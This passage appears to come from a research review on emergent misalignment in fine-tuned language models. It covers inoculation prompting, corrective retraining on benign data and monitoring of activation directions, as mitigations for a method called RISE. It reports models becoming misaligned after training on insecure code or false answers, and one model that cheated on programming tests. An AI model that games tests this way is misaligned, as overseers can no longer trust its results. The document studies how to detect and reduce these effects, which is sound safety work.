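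The prompt's wording matters, since one stating that the model's code "often has a subtle error of some sort" also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention an error did not. In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues report that prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. However, Tan and colleagues found that their models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so the method limited how far the behaviour spread but did not remove it.

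Later tests are less favourable. In the test most similar to training on wrong mathematical answers, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 trivia questions with confident, false answers and an inoculation prompt, then repeated that prompt at test time. The share of GPT-4.1's replies to unrelated questions that were misaligned was 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written the false answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect. But using its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar experiment.

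The method has also had some success in reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues cite a 75–90% reduction in the misalignment that followed from cheating in a production system. They also propose a variant for behaviour that no prompt can elicit. A small set of extra weights is trained on the bad behaviour, kept attached but frozen during the main training, and then discarded. The variant left fewer unexpected triggers than prompting did, but the uncertainty intervals were too wide to show how much better it was overall.

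Inoculation prompting does not suit RISE. If each pair's prompt included a request for an error, DPO would reward the model for ignoring the request, since the chosen step is correct. Inoculation prompting would suit models that learn to write errors, such as the PNS generator or an editor fine-tuned on successful edits. Their prompts could state that the solution should be wrong.

### Benign examples afterwards

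If an audit finds misalignment, a little more training may remove most of it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 updates of four answers each, 0.1% of its replies were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of updates. Askin and colleagues restored their models almost completely by training them on good answers from nearly any combination of subject and task.

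Some effects lasted longer. In a wider set of tests by Wang and colleagues, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 updates, and the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. When Dubiński and colleagues used as many as 10,000 harmless conversations, the standard questions drew almost no misaligned answers, but with the coding prompt the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher. At that rate, a sample of 300 independent answers would contain no misaligned ones 29% of the time.

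All these models had imitated bad answers, so the results may not carry over to damage from preference training. Imitating correct mathematics solutions lowered Qwen2-7B's scores on puzzles and code, so when retraining a model trained with RISE, benign examples from many subjects are probably safer than mathematics solutions alone. The whole audit has to be run again on the retrained model.

### Watching the model's internal activity

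Monitoring internal features can reveal a change before it appears in any reply. Wang and colleagues compared each direction's average activity before and after fine-tuning. In their main set of models, the increase in the toxic persona direction's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, and in some cases a single prompt was enough. The same direction became more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, although that model had scored 0% on the 44 prompts.

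The method can find relevant directions even without the right test questions. When Wang and colleagues looked only at activity on the training data, the toxic persona direction and three directions linked to sarcasm were among the 100 whose activity had increased most. But they already knew what kind of harm to look for, a grader could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief. They regard this as a relatively easy case.

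For RISE, a researcher would first need a sparse autoencoder for Qwen2-7B, because directions from GPT-4o do not carry over to it. The toxic persona may be the wrong direction to watch, since it did not make GPT-4o less accurate, and subtly wrong advice also activated a direction linked to understatement. Tracking several directions in all four versions of the model would be better. If a direction became more active only in the RISE version, that would not prove harm, but it would be a good reason to test that version on many more prompts.
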